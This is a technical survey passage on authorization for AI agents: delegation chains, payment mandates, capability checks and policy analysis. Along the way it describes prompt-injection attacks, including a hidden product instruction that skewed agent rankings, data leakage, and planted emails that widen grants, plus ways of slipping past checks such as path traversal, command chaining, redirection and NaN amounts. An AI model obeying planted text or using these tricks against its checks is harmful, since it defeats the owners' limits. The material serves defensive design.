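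Existing credential libraries also do only part of the checking. They check one credential at a time, covering its signature, dates and status, and perhaps whether the issuer is on a list. If a shop's owner authorises one agent and that agent authorises another, the verifier must also put the credentials in order, confirm that the right party signed each one and make sure that no agent widened its grant. KYA-OS's reference implementation uses new code for this work and a separate component to check the signatures. A standard library may reject a valid KYA-OS credential because it looks for the presenter in the subject field, where KYA-OS puts the capability.

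KYA-OS gains accountability. It is the only specification in the survey that fully meets Zagidulin and Caballero's test for distinguishing an agent from the person or organisation responsible for it. The verifier works out who is responsible afresh each time. The server also signs its responses, so neither side can easily deny a tool call later.

Zagidulin and Caballero recommend several safeguards for using credentials as permissions. The table lists them alongside errors that could occur in the refund example.

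| Safeguard | Error it prevents | KYA-OS | dSD-JWT draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give permissions their own credential type and reject extra fields** | The verifier reads "works for shop A" as permission to issue refunds | yes | no |
| **Name both the resource and the allowed actions** | A permission for shop A also works at shop B | yes | left to applications |
| **Reject any limit the verifier doesn't understand** | The verifier ignores the €50 limit | yes | no |
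| **Check every delegation for widening** | A second agent raises its own limit | yes | no |
| **Require a signature on each request from the key the credential names** | A thief uses a copied credential | yes | yes |
| **Send all the delegations with the request, or specify where to find them** | The verifier cannot trace the permission to the owner | looks them up in a registry | sends them with the token |

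They consider credentials a reasonable choice for an organisation that already uses them and controls both ends of the system. Where agents cross company boundaries, they prefer zCaps or UCAN for the permission, with a credential at the start of the chain to identify the operator. This preference is unsurprising, since Zagidulin comes from the Interop Alliance, which publishes the zCap guide, and Karp contributed to the survey. But the lost key separation and missing chain checks are properties of the formats, which anyone can confirm. The recommended combination also keeps most of the accountability, because the operator credential identifies the responsible company.

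### Payment mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies these ideas to shopping, using signed permissions called mandates. It secures the mandates as SD-JWTs and chains them together with Oliver's format. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it directly. If not, they approve an open mandate in advance, which sets limits but doesn't yet refer to a particular basket. In one of AP2's samples, the mandate covers one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9, from an approved merchant, and expires after an hour. The purchase then works as follows:

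1. The shopping agent drafts the open mandates, which include its own public key.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows the terms to the user and obtains consent. The user's credential or the agent's provider then supplies the signature.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs its contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase, which contain a hash of the merchant's signed basket.
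5. The merchant checks the basket against the open checkout mandate. The company that supplies the card details does the same for the payment mandate.
6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

AP2 defines some of the meaning that dSD-JWT leaves undefined, including limits on items and merchants. A verifier must refuse a purchase if it doesn't recognise one of the limits. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a companion standard, and its *AP2 Mandates* describes how it carries AP2 mandates. In UCP, the checkout mandate contains the merchant's signed terms in full, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's signature.

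Under AP2, an agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, because otherwise it could buy several baskets with one approval. This rule depends heavily on the agent's compliance, yet AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. The company that supplies the card details would therefore be wise to keep its own record of used mandates.

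A valid mandate also doesn't show that the agent chose well. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested an earlier version of AP2 with agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for outdoor basketball shoes, and one product's description contained a hidden instruction to rank it first. That product came first in all ten trials with the instruction and in none of the ten without it. Every signature remained valid because the attack took effect before anyone signed.

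In a second attack, Debi and colleagues posed as a user and asked for other customers' data. The agents disclosed some of it in two of ten trials. The system had let a language model decide whose records to open, although ordinary code could have compared the request with the logged-in user. The failure therefore has little to do with mandates.

These results come from one model and ten trials per attack, so they show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed elsewhere. The first attack counted as a success whenever the product topped the ranking, even if nobody bought it. In the version Debi and colleagues tested, the user still had to approve the basket and might have noticed the wrong shoes. An absent user can't check the basket, so the limits in the open mandate matter more. A mandate for one model of shoe would block the attacker's product, but a mandate for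 any outdoor basketball shoe might let it through.

### Proving permission without showing the reasons

Selective disclosure hides whole claims, but a verifier sometimes needs to know whether a hidden value meets a condition. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) built a prototype that applies such proofs to an agent's permission.

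Suppose shop A allows only agents with a certain internal clearance to issue refunds, and doesn't want an outside gateway to learn the clearance levels. The agent's software sends the gateway a public identifier $id$, a hash $h$ of its planned actions, a nonce and a time. It also sends a proof that it knows private values that satisfy three conditions:

- $\text{Poseidon}(sk, \rho) = id$. The software knows the secret $sk$ and the random number $\rho$ behind the agent's identifier. Poseidon is a hash function that suits such proofs.
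- $\text{SHA256}(plan) = h$. The proof concerns this plan and no other.
- $P(attrs, plan) = 1$. The plan and the agent's private attributes, such as its clearance, satisfy the policy $P$.

The gateway checks the proof and separately confirms that the nonce is new and the time is within the permitted window. It never receives the secret, the attributes or the plan.

A developer first translates the policy into arithmetic constraints, 531 in the prototype. A one-time setup then produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them. Over 20 runs on a desktop processor, it took about 62 milliseconds to prepare the private values, 352 to make a proof and 309 to check it. The proof was 805 bytes. Each timing includes starting a new program, so the cryptography alone is faster. The total of about 0.7 seconds would be tolerable for a refund but slow for an agent that makes hundreds of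 calls. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández measured only this policy, and changing it requires a new set of constraints.

The prototype only partly hides the plan. Its hash of the plan has no salt, so a gateway could test a guess, such as a €45 refund on order 3108, by hashing that plan and checking for a match. The payment service also needs to receive the order and the amount at some point to make the payment.

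A more serious gap is that none of the three conditions requires an issuer to have vouched for the attributes, so a dishonest agent could supply whatever clearance the policy requires. A verifiable credential could close this gap if the proof also showed that a trusted issuer had signed the attributes. That would make the proof larger and slower, and the prototype doesn't attempt it.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also stress that the proof, however well it hides its inputs, shows only that a particular plan satisfies the policy. The agent's software could obtain approval for a €45 refund and then send a different request. To prevent this, the component that issues the refund would have to compare the request it receives with the approved plan, but the prototype does not implement this check.

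## How does a verifier check that a request lies within the grant?

A grant and a request can both have valid signatures and still not match. The subset check compares them. In the notation of sets, it tests whether

$$\text{effects}(\text{request}) \subseteq \text{effects}(\text{grant}).$$

The left side contains every effect the request would have. Often there is only one, such as a €30 refund on order 3108. If the payment service also emails the customer a receipt, the grant has to allow both effects.

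The right side contains everything the owner has allowed, which is usually too much to list. Even the shop's small grant allows 5,000 different amounts, from one cent to €50, on every order of shop A. A grant therefore contains a rule $\varphi$, where $\varphi(a)$ is true when the grant allows the argument values $a$ in a request.

A grant *covers* a request if its rule is true for that request, and the verifier checks this every time the agent acts. Comparing two grants is harder. One grant is *contained* in another if it allows nothing the other forbids. Containment matters when an agent passes on part of its grant, when an owner rewrites a grant, and when someone installs a tool that declares what it needs.

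### Testing one request

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) defines both tests for CapScope, a checker for agents that write code. A capability in CapScope is a pair $(e, \varphi)$, where $e$ is a type of effect (reading a file, writing a file or running a command) and $\varphi$ is a rule about the arguments. The capability covers a tool call with arguments $a$ if the tool has effect type $e$ and $\varphi(a)$ is true. The host keeps each agent's capabilities outside the model's context and runs a call only if at least one of them covers it.

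For example, a capability to write anywhere under `src/` covers a call that writes `src/parser.py`. It doesn't cover a call that only reads `src/parser.py`, or one that writes `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords.

Bouras and colleagues are careful not to call CapScope a full capability system. The model still names a file with ordinary text, and the host then looks for a matching capability. Miller and colleagues warned about this arrangement, in which a program tries every capability it holds.

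The shop's rule for a refund is

$$\varphi(\text{order}, \text{amount}) = \big[\text{shop}(\text{order}) = A\big] \land \big[1 \le \text{amount} \le 5000\big],$$

with the amount in cents. The €200 total and the 18:00 deadline also apply, but they depend on earlier refunds and the clock, so assume for now that both are satisfied. The table runs three requests through the check.

| Line of the check | €30 on order 3108 (shop A) | €80 on order 3108 (shop A) | €30 on order 5521 (shop B) |
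|---|---|---|---|
| **1. The tool is "refund", and its only fields are an order and an amount** | pass | pass | pass |
| **2. The order belongs to shop A** | pass | pass | fail |
| **3. The amount is a whole number of cents** | pass (3000) | pass (8000) | not reached |
| **4. The amount is from 1 to 5000** | pass | fail | not reached |
| **Result** | allow | refuse | refuse |

For line 2, the verifier has to look up the order in the payment service's own records. If the call had a `shop` field and the verifier relied on it, a planted email could get the model to write "shop: A" next to an order from shop B.

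### Testing one grant against another

In CapScope, a capability $c' = (e, \varphi')$ is "no broader than" $c = (e, \varphi)$ if both have the same effect type and

$$\forall a.\ \varphi'(a) \Rightarrow \varphi(a).$$

In words, $c$ allows every call that $c'$ allows. A grant for refunds of up to €20 at shop A is no broader than the shop's grant of up to €50. A grant of up to €80 is broader, because it allows a €60 refund and the shop's grant does not.

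One such counterexample shows that containment fails, but successful examples cannot show that it holds, however many there are. A developer who checked the €80 grant with refunds of €10, €20 and €50 would find that both grants allow all three. *AutoCedar* (2026), which covers automatic policy writing, similarly contrasts testing, which compares policies on a finite list of requests, with symbolic analysis, which covers all requests.

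With simpler grants, containment takes only a few lookups. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, studies skills, which are extensions that other people write for an agent. Each capability is a pair $(r, \ell)$ of a resource type, such as the file system or the network, and an access level. The levels run from none through read and write to admin, and $\ell \sqsubseteq \ell'$ means that $\ell$ is no higher than $\ell'$. Two operations do the checking:

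$$\text{Permits}(C, (r, \ell)) = \exists (r', \ell') \in C.\ r' = r \land \ell \sqsubseteq \ell'$$

$$\text{IsSubsetOf}(C_1, C_2) = \forall (r, \ell) \in C_1.\ \text{Permits}(C_2, (r, \ell))$$

Permits checks for a capability on the same resource with at least the required level, and IsSubsetOf repeats this check for every capability in a set. A third operation, Violations, lists the capabilities that fail. If a skill declares that it reads files, but analysis of its code finds that it also writes them, Violations returns (file system, write), because write is a higher level than read.

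This simple check cannot distinguish between requests that need the same capability. All three refunds in the table above need the capability to write to the payment system, so Permits would give the same answer for each.

CapScope's rules can be more detailed, but its comparison can reject a harmless grant. When an agent requests capabilities to give to another agent, the host accepts each one only if it is no broader than a single capability in the available set. For example, if the set contains one capability for refunds of up to €30 and another for refunds from €30.01 to €50, the host would reject a request for one capability covering refunds of up to €50, even though the two together allow all the same refunds. This error is safe because the host never accepts a capability that is too broad.

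### Keeping the parts of a grant together

A grant often limits several things at once. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, propose a checker for agents that pass work and data to each other. Data carries labels such as "confidential contract", and each place where data can end up, such as an email address or a note in a database, is called a sink. The checker permits an action under a capability only if all of these conditions hold:

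- The agent that proposes the action is the capability's holder.
- The purpose of the action falls within the purpose of the grant.
- The operation is in the granted set of operations.
- Every label on the data is in the granted set of labels.
- The sink is in the granted set of sinks.
- Nobody has revoked the capability or any capability it came from.

In one example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and one agent delegates the formatting to another. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the second agent to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The second agent may transmit data and handle data with the contract's confidentiality label, but its only permitted sink (destination) is the reply to the user, so the checker refuses the request.

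When a grant has more than one purpose, a verifier that checks actions and resources against separate lists can approve a combination that nobody granted. Suppose an agent may read file A and write file B, so its grant consists of the pairs (read, A) and (write, B). If a developer stores these as a list of actions, {read, write}, and a list of files, {A, B}, a request to write file A passes because "write" is in the first list and "A" is in the second.

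If a grant consists of $n$ pairs, each with a different action and a different resource, the flattened lists allow $n^2$ combinations, of which $n^2 - n$ are unintended. With five pairs, that is 20 out of 25. For example, if the support agent may refund orders of shop A and look up orders of shop B, flattening would also let it refund orders of shop B.

DelegateGuard's grants list labels, operations and sinks in separate sets, so a grant meant to let an agent send confidential clauses to the user and public ones to a company noticeboard would also let it post the confidential clauses on the noticeboard. The owner can avoid this by issuing two capabilities, because the checker tests each action against one capability at a time. The problem would not have appeared in Tran-Truong and colleagues' main benchmark, because every workflow there has only one legitimate sink.

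*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reaches a similar result for checks that combine claims from several services, such as a grant from one and an approval from another. A check that tests each claim separately, but not whether the claims fit together, can allow an unauthorised action even if every service was honest.

### Empty lists and unknown fields

If a developer forgets to declare what a tool does, its list of effects is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the subset check passes no matter how narrow the grant is. The verifier should therefore assume that a tool with a missing list could do anything, and refuse the request.

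The same problem can arise wherever a check compares sets. In DelegateGuard, data without labels would pass the label test automatically, so Tran-Truong and colleagues bar unlabelled data from leaving the system by default. In Bhardwaj's framework, an empty list of violations counts as proof that a skill stays within its declared capabilities, but this holds only if the analysis found everything the skill does.

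An empty list in a grant can also mean "no limits". If a bug drops the conditions from a UCAN grant before the owner signs it, the empty list lets every amount pass. UCAN also treats an empty list of alternatives as true, whereas ordinary logic treats it as false because no alternative holds.

A verifier can misread even a complete list of conditions, because UCAN versions differ in how they combine them. In the current drafts, a request must meet every condition in a grant's list, but in an older version by Zelenka, Holmgren and colleagues, it had to meet only one of the caveats listed for an action. Their example lets someone update a blog post if it is a draft, or if it is a published post and the day is Monday. Under the older rule, if the shop's owner wrote "shop A" and "at most €50" as separate caveats, a €900 refund at shop A would pass, and so would a €30 refund at shop B. The owner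 would have to put both limits in one caveat to enforce them together.

Unknown fields raise a similar problem. Suppose the payment service adds an optional `destination` field, which sends a refund to a different bank account, but a rule written earlier limits only the order and the amount. A UCAN condition applies only to the arguments it names, so the rule wouldn't restrict the new field. The published algorithm for ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's checker, also checks only the listed arguments against their permitted values. Line 1 of the refund check therefore refuses any unexpected field.

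A grant can also contain a condition that the verifier doesn't understand. Zelenka and colleagues required the service to refuse the request in that case, as Kroehl's draft and AP2 do. The current UCAN text adds a sensible exception for conditions on capabilities that the request doesn't use.

A checker should refuse a request unless it has a positive reason to allow it. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, refuses a call if preparation for the check fails, if an explicit prohibition matches, or if no permission matches. If a matching permission has a requirement that is not yet met, Agenra pauses the call unless a prohibition also matches.

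### Text that hides a wider request

A verifier usually receives text and has to work out what it refers to. If the tool interprets the text differently, it may do something the verifier did not approve.

File paths are a common case. The path `src/../.env` starts with `src/`, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to `.env`. A shortcut inside `src/` can also point to a file outside that folder. Comparing only the letters would fail for `src-private/keys` too, because it starts with `src` but is in a different folder. CapScope resolves the dots and shortcuts to find a path's final location, then tests whether that location is the permitted folder or lies below it.

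Commands are harder to check, because one line can contain several. A rule that allows any line starting with `pytest`, a program that runs tests, also allows `pytest; curl ...`, which runs the tests and then contacts a website. CapScope splits the line and checks each command separately. It rejects a line that uses one command's output to build another, because the verifier can't determine what the finished command would be.

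Wildcards can allow more than their author intended. In UCAN, the pattern `*@example.com` matches any text that ends with "@example.com". If a mail program accepts several addresses in one field, the pattern also matches "thief@elsewhere.com, bob@example.com". When the recipients are in a list, the author has to choose whether "any" or "all" of them must match. An owner who wants to keep mail inside the company needs "all", because "any" requires only one matching recipient. A worked example in the UCAN specification uses "any" and so allows an email to Bob at example.com and Carol at another company.

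A grant can widen after the owner signs it. A UCAN grant for `/refund` also covers subcommands that the service adds later. If the shop's payment service introduces `/refund/without-order`, agents with the older grant may use it immediately, subject to any conditions in the grant.

The general remedy is to convert a request into one standard form before comparing it with the grant. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applies this to agents that can reach the same result through different interfaces. Its checker identifies the route an action would take, converts the action into standard form, and then compares the action's effect with the grant. A refund would then have to meet the same limit whether the agent called a payment service or clicked a button on a web page.

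### Numbers that slip past a limit

An early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was NaN. NaN, short for "not a number", is a value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Testing whether NaN is greater than 50, or any other number, returns false, so a check that refuses amounts greater than the limit doesn't refuse NaN.

Mellafe Zuvic used a set of deliberately awkward requests to find the fault, and then reversed the test. ScopeGate now allows an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the limit. It refuses everything else, including infinity and the true-or-false values that some programming languages treat as 1 and 0. It also refuses the request if any error occurs during the check.

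The lower bound also matters because the UCAN condition `["<=", ".amount", 50]` accepts a refund of −900, which some payment systems might treat as a charge to the customer.

The same condition rejects an amount given as text, such as `"900"`. But an owner could write the limit as `["not", [">", ".amount", 50]]`, meaning "not more than 50". For the text `"900"`, the inner comparison is false, so "not" makes the whole condition true. If the payment service then converts the text to a number, the attacker gets €900. The two versions of the limit are equivalent for ordinary numbers, so the mistake is easy to miss in testing.

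### Tools that do more than they declare

The checks described so far rely on knowing what a tool does with its arguments. That is reasonable for a refund, because the verifier itself calls the payment service, but much less reasonable for tools that run other people's code.

CapScope can allow an agent to run only `pytest`. But `pytest` executes the project's own files, so an attacker who can change a test can make it delete files or contact a website. CapScope also permits common search commands such as `grep`, which can read files outside the folders that the agent's file-reading tool may open. Before checking a command, CapScope's parser removes redirections, which send the command's output to a file. `pytest > src/keys.py` therefore passes as `pytest` and overwrites a source file, even if the agent has no capability to write. Bouras and colleagues leave these effects to a sandbox, where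 the operating system limits what a running program can reach.

Tools from other companies may also be described dishonestly. Bhardwaj notes that a Model Context Protocol server describes the inputs and outputs of its tools but not the permissions they need. A server presented as a file-search tool could also run shell commands, and the protocol cannot detect this.

Bhardwaj's program SkillFortify examines a skill's code before anyone installs it. It infers which resources the code could use and runs IsSubsetOf to compare them with the skill's declaration. Bhardwaj proves that if the analysis finds no violation, no operation in the code exceeds the declaration, but the proof applies to a simplified model of the code. The analysis may miss a command that a skill assembles while it runs, and the component for checking skills at run time has been designed but not yet built.

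In tests on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms, and its reported score implies that it missed 20 malicious skills. Bhardwaj also reports that tracing how information flows through the code caught nothing that simple pattern matching missed. SkillFortify is therefore useful for rejecting bad skills, but a clean result does not justify running a skill without a sandbox.

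### Which rules can a computer compare?

Whether a computer can decide containment depends on how the owner may write the rules.

| Type of rule | Example of containment | How to test it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finite set** | shop A is within {shop A, shop C} | look up each member | easy |
| **Interval** | €0.01–€20 is within €0.01–€50 | compare both ends | easy |
| **Path prefix** | `src/parser/` is within `src/` | compare the folders one by one | easy |
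| **Regular expression** | order numbers of the form "A-" plus four digits are within "A-" plus any digits | search for a text that matches only the first pattern | can be very costly |
| **Arbitrary code** | orders that one program accepts are within those another accepts | no method works for every program | undecidable |

A regular expression is a text pattern that can include repetition and alternatives. Testing one text against it is usually quick, but comparing two patterns means considering every possible text, and the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the patterns' length.

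If grants can contain arbitrary code, a verifier may be able to check every request but still be unable to compare two grants. Suppose a grant allows a refund on order number $n$ only if a given program P stops within $n$ steps. The verifier can check a request for order 3108 by running P for 3,108 steps. But this grant is contained in one that allows no refunds only if P never stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program.

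Designers therefore restrict the rules. CapScope's definition permits any $\varphi$, but its software stores only path prefixes and lists of permitted commands. UCAN leaves out regular expressions and has a single wildcard. Madhira proposes a shared set of constraint types for grants that pass between companies, with rules for narrowing them.

When a grant joins its limits only with "and", the verifier can compare them one at a time. A grant for shop A up to €20 is within a grant for shops A and C up to €50, because shop A is one of the permitted shops and €20 is less than €50. Exceptions and alternatives make the comparison harder, since one part of a policy may prohibit a request that another part allows. In that case, the verifier can use a general-purpose solver.

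### What Cedar's analyser can prove

Cedar is an open-source language for access policies, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses and helps to develop. A Cedar policy permits or forbids requests, and a request succeeds if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does. The shop's owner could write this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource in Shop::"A"
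) when {
  context.amount_cents >= 1 &&
  context.amount_cents <= 5000
};
```

To test whether policy set $P_1$ is contained in $P_2$, Cedar's analyser translates both into logical formulas. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for a request that $P_1$ allows and $P_2$ refuses. If no such request exists, $P_1$ is contained in $P_2$. Any request the solver finds is a counterexample.

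If a developer tidying the policy above deleted the line with the lower bound, ordinary tests with refunds of €30 and €80 would give the same results as before. The analyser would find that the new version allows requests that the old one refused, such as a refund of minus one cent.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example of the opposite mistake. A photo-sharing service let users see their own photos and other people's public image files. A developer split this policy into three, one of which forbade access to private photos. Cedar's analyser reported that the new set was less permissive, because owners could no longer see their own private photos. It classifies a change as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, where incomparable means that each version allows something the other refuses. It can also prove that a policy never causes an error, or that a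 set of policies allows everything or nothing.

A fault in the analyser could make a broad policy look narrow. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how AWS guards against this with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The proofs establish that the analyser is sound and complete. If it reports that a property holds, the property holds for every valid request, and if it reports a violation, some real request causes it. The proofs also revealed subtle bugs in the translation to formulas. On eight example applications, the analyser took less than 20 milliseconds to build each query and less than 40 to solve it, and it found possible mistakes in three of the applications. A service could therefore run it whenever someone changes a policy. An ordinary refund doesn't need a solver, because the verifier only has to evaluate the policy once.

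These proofs apply to requests that fit a schema, where the developer declares the types of users, resources and actions. They also assume that the data is well-formed, for example that no group contains itself. They don't show that the action called "refund" does no more than make a refund, or that €50 was the right limit.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier like Cedar's for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which many systems use for short rules. In one example, an engineer assumes that every request uses a network port numbered either above 1024 or no higher than 80, and the verifier finds the counterexample 81. It can also prove that one condition implies another, which is the form a containment test takes.

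### Combining several grants

An agent may hold several grants, and designers disagree about whether it may combine them in one request. For example, the warehouse manager might let the support agent look up orders, the finance manager might let it issue refunds, and a single request might need both permissions.

Kuri (2025), in *Vouchsafe*, would refuse it. Vouchsafe is a system of signed tokens that a verifier can check without a network connection. The verifier starts with a list of identities it trusts and a maximum scope for each, where a scope is a set of permissions. It then follows a path of tokens, in which each one endorses the next within a stated scope. The scope of a path $p$ is the intersection of all these sets:

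$$\text{scope}(p) = s_r \cap \bigcap_{v \in p} \text{scope}(v) \cap \text{scope}(t).$$

Here $s_r$ is the maximum for the trusted identity, each $v$ is an endorsement along the path, and $t$ is the token under evaluation. The verifier accepts a request only if a single path contains every permission the request needs. It never merges the scopes of different paths, so neither the warehouse manager's path nor the finance manager's path authorises the request.

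The older version of UCAN by Zelenka and colleagues would allow the request. It merged grants into their union, which includes everything that any of them allowed. Its example combines permission to add files to a folder of pictures with permission to overwrite files in one subfolder of holiday photos from Hawaii. The union lets the holder do both, but not overwrite pictures in the rest of the folder, because it keeps each action with its resource, unlike a flattened list. The older version also let a service define cases in which several grants together justified an action that none allowed alone. In the current drafts, each grant has one subject, one command and one list of conditions.

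Kuri's rule makes it easier to trace who authorised a request, because all the authority for it comes from one path. But the rule gives less protection than it seems to, because the agent can split the request, sending the lookup under one path and the refund under the other.

This is harmless for refunds, but some combinations of permissions are risky. Suppose one manager lets an agent read customer records and another lets it email outside suppliers. Each call passes its own check, but the agent can combine the calls to send the customer list outside the company. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers look for pairs of permitted tools that together disclose more than a task requires, and judges that most deployments cannot yet show that they limit such pairs.

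DelegateGuard addresses this case with labels that stay on customer records after the agent reads them. The checker then blocks the agent from sending those records under a capability for supplier emails that doesn't include their label. This protection ends once a grant allows a label to go to an outside recipient. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a checker which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks through a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. For example, if the agent may email a supplier one customer's delivery address, such a checker would also let it send ten thousand, because the labels and destination are the same.

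## How is a grant narrowed when one agent delegates to another?

An agent with a large job often starts other agents to do parts of it. The shop's support agent might hand complaints about late parcels to a sub-agent, which starts a helper for each customer. Zagidulin and Caballero argue that the only alternative to delegating authority is impersonation, for example when the support agent pastes its own token into the sub-agent's prompt. The payment service then can't tell the two agents apart, and the owner can't revoke one agent's access without revoking the other's.

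The support agent delegates by signing a new grant for the sub-agent. Passing on a grant no wider than one's own is called attenuation. The sequence of grants from the owner to the agent that finally acts is called a delegation chain.

### Three hops with the refund grant

Suppose shop A's refund grant passes through three hops:

- At 09:00 the owner lets the support agent refund up to €50 per order until 18:00.
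- At 13:00 the support agent lets a sub-agent refund up to €20 per order until 15:00.
- At 14:00 the sub-agent reads an email with planted text and signs a grant that lets a helper refund up to €30 per order until 15:00.

The helper then requests a €30 refund on order 3108. The request is within the helper's own grant and the owner's, but the verifier must refuse it because the support agent passed on only €20. The verifier has to check every hop to detect this.

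| Check | Owner to support agent | Support agent to sub-agent | Sub-agent to helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signature** | valid | valid | valid |
| **Continuity** | the signer acts for shop A's owner | the signer held the owner's grant | the signer held the support agent's grant |
| **Actions** | refund | refund | refund |
| **Resource** | orders of shop A | orders of shop A | orders of shop A |
| **Caveat on amount** | at most €50 | at most €20 | at most €30, so refuse |
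| **Expiry** | 18:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 |

Continuity means that the holder of each grant signs the next one. Without this check, a stranger could copy the grant that the owner gave the support agent, sign a €20 grant for a helper and present the two together. Both signatures would be valid and the second amount would be smaller than the first, even though the support agent had delegated nothing. The verifier must also confirm that the helper signed its request with the key in the last grant.

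### Why the last grant cannot exceed the first

Let $G_1$ be the set of effects that the owner's grant allows, $G_2$ the set that the next grant allows, and so on up to $G_n$. At every hop, the verifier tests whether $G_{k+1} \subseteq G_k$. If all these tests pass, then

$$G_n \subseteq G_{n-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq G_1.$$

The proof is by induction. $G_1$ lies within itself. If $G_k$ lies within $G_1$ and $G_{k+1}$ lies within $G_k$, then every effect in $G_{k+1}$ is also in $G_k$, and therefore in $G_1$. Repeating this step shows that $G_n$ lies within $G_1$, however long the chain is. The proof assumes nothing about the agents. A hijacked agent can sign a grant for any amount, but it can't make the verifier accept one wider than its own grant.

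The proof fails if the verifier skips a hop. If it checks the request only against the helper's grant, it approves the €30 refund, and would approve €900 if the sub-agent had written €900 in that grant. Comparing the last grant with the one before it isn't enough either. If the support agent had given the sub-agent €500 and the sub-agent had given the helper €400, that check would pass, but the helper could refund eight times the owner's limit. Comparing the last grant directly with the first would catch that, but would miss the support agent's €20 limit.

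The proof also covers only one request at a time. The owner limits the support agent to €200 in total, but the agent could give ten sub-agents €200 each, and each grant would pass. The sub-agents could then refund €2,000 between them unless the verifier counts every refund against the owner's €200 limit.

### Macaroons: adding conditions without comparing grants

A verifier can get the same guarantee by testing the request against every grant in the chain and allowing it only if they all permit it. This avoids comparing the grants' rules with each other, which can be slow or even impossible when the rules are complicated.

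*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a kind of web cookie, called a macaroon, that any holder can narrow by adding caveats. Macaroons are built from HMACs, authentication codes computed from a message and a secret key. An HMAC resembles a signature, but the same key both makes and checks it.

Suppose the payment service has a secret key $K$ and issues a macaroon for refunds at shop A. It computes a code for the macaroon's identifier, then uses that code as the key for the next message, which is the owner's caveat. The support agent continues in the same way:

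$$t_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier})$$
$$t_1 = \text{HMAC}(t_0, \text{"amount} \le 50\text{"})$$
$$t_2 = \text{HMAC}(t_1, \text{"amount} \le 20\text{"})$$

The support agent receives the identifier, the €50 caveat and $t_1$. It computes $t_2$ by itself, then gives the sub-agent the identifier, both caveats and $t_2$, but not $t_1$. The sub-agent cannot remove the €20 caveat, because it would need $t_1$, which is infeasible to compute from $t_2$. When a request arrives, the payment service recomputes the codes in order, starting from $K$, and compares the last one with the code it received. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

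If the sub-agent adds "amount ≤ 30" for the helper, the new caveat has no effect, because the €20 caveat still applies. The payment service refuses a €30 refund but allows one for €15.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. The shop's owner could require a fraud-detection service's approval for each refund, which the agent would have to fetch and send with the refund request. Birgisson and colleagues regard these third-party caveats as their main innovation.

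Macaroons take little computation, and an agent can narrow one without contacting anybody. But they are bearer tokens, and the codes don't show who added each caveat. Only the target service can check a macaroon, because only it has $K$. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over systems based on signed certificates, such as SPKI, are efficiency and ease of adoption. They also outline a public-key version that other parties could check. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for both kinds. Macaroons still had no standard when Madden (2024) listed reasons not to use them.

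### How zCap, UCAN and KYA-OS narrow a grant

zCap, UCAN and KYA-OS use signatures, so each hop identifies the key that signed it. An agent can add a hop offline, by signing a new grant with its own key. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, all three formats require the verifier to check every hop for widening, but they allow narrowing in different places.

| | zCap | UCAN | KYA-OS |
|---|---|---|---|
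| **Actions** | a subset of the previous list | the same command or a longer path, such as `/refund/create` after `/refund` | a subset of the previous list |
| **Resource** | the same web address or an extension of it | the same subject, narrowed by conditions on the request | identical at every hop |
| **Caveats** | a reserved field that deployed systems don't use | each hop can add conditions | each caveat must reappear, at least as narrow as before |
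| **Expiry** | no later than before | the period that all the grants share | no later than before |

zCap suits resources that form a hierarchy. If the owner's grant covers `/shops/A/refunds`, the support agent can pass on `/shops/A/refunds/3108` for a single order. Amounts are more awkward. If the owner's address ends in `?max=50`, the support agent can't change 50 to 20, because the new address has to begin with the old one. It could append a second limit, as in `?max=50&max=20`, but a service that reads only the first value would still allow €50.

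The amount is easier to limit in UCAN. The support agent adds the condition that the amount is at most 20, and the request has to satisfy this condition as well as the owner's. But the core specification has no standard rules for addresses, so each service has to define what its commands and arguments refer to.

In KYA-OS, the support agent can lower the maximum amount from €50 to €20. An agent must copy any caveat it doesn't recognise word for word into the next grant, so that the limit still applies. But the resource in KYA-OS is a whole server, and the agent can't narrow it to one shop or one order. The agent can pass on only action names listed in its own grant. If the owner listed just "refund", the support agent can't pass on "refund-order-3108".

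The formats also differ in how the verifier obtains the earlier grants. A zCap request must contain every delegated grant in the chain, so the verifier doesn't have to fetch any. A UCAN refers to earlier grants by their hashes, and the verifier can fetch them from wherever the deployment stores them. In KYA-OS, the verifier looks them up in a registry, which becomes a dependency when the agents belong to different companies.

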